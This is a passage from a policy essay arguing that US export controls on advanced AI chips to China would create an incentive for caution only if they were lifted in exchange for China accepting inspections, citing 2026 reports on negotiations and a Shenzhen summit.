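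The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but the restrictions don't depend on whether China accepts inspections. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the United States kept export controls out of the September negotiations, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American curbs on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen summit. Controls like these may slow China down, but they give it no reason to be careful. If access to chips is worth $50 billion to a country, controls that would be lifted in return for inspections add $50 billion to the case for accepting them, while controls that would stay in place either way add nothing.

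Many American politicians would reject using chips this way, because it would mean selling a rival more computing power in return for promises. The approach would work better now than later, because once China can make enough good chips of its own, the United States will have little to offer or withhold. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times say further restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.
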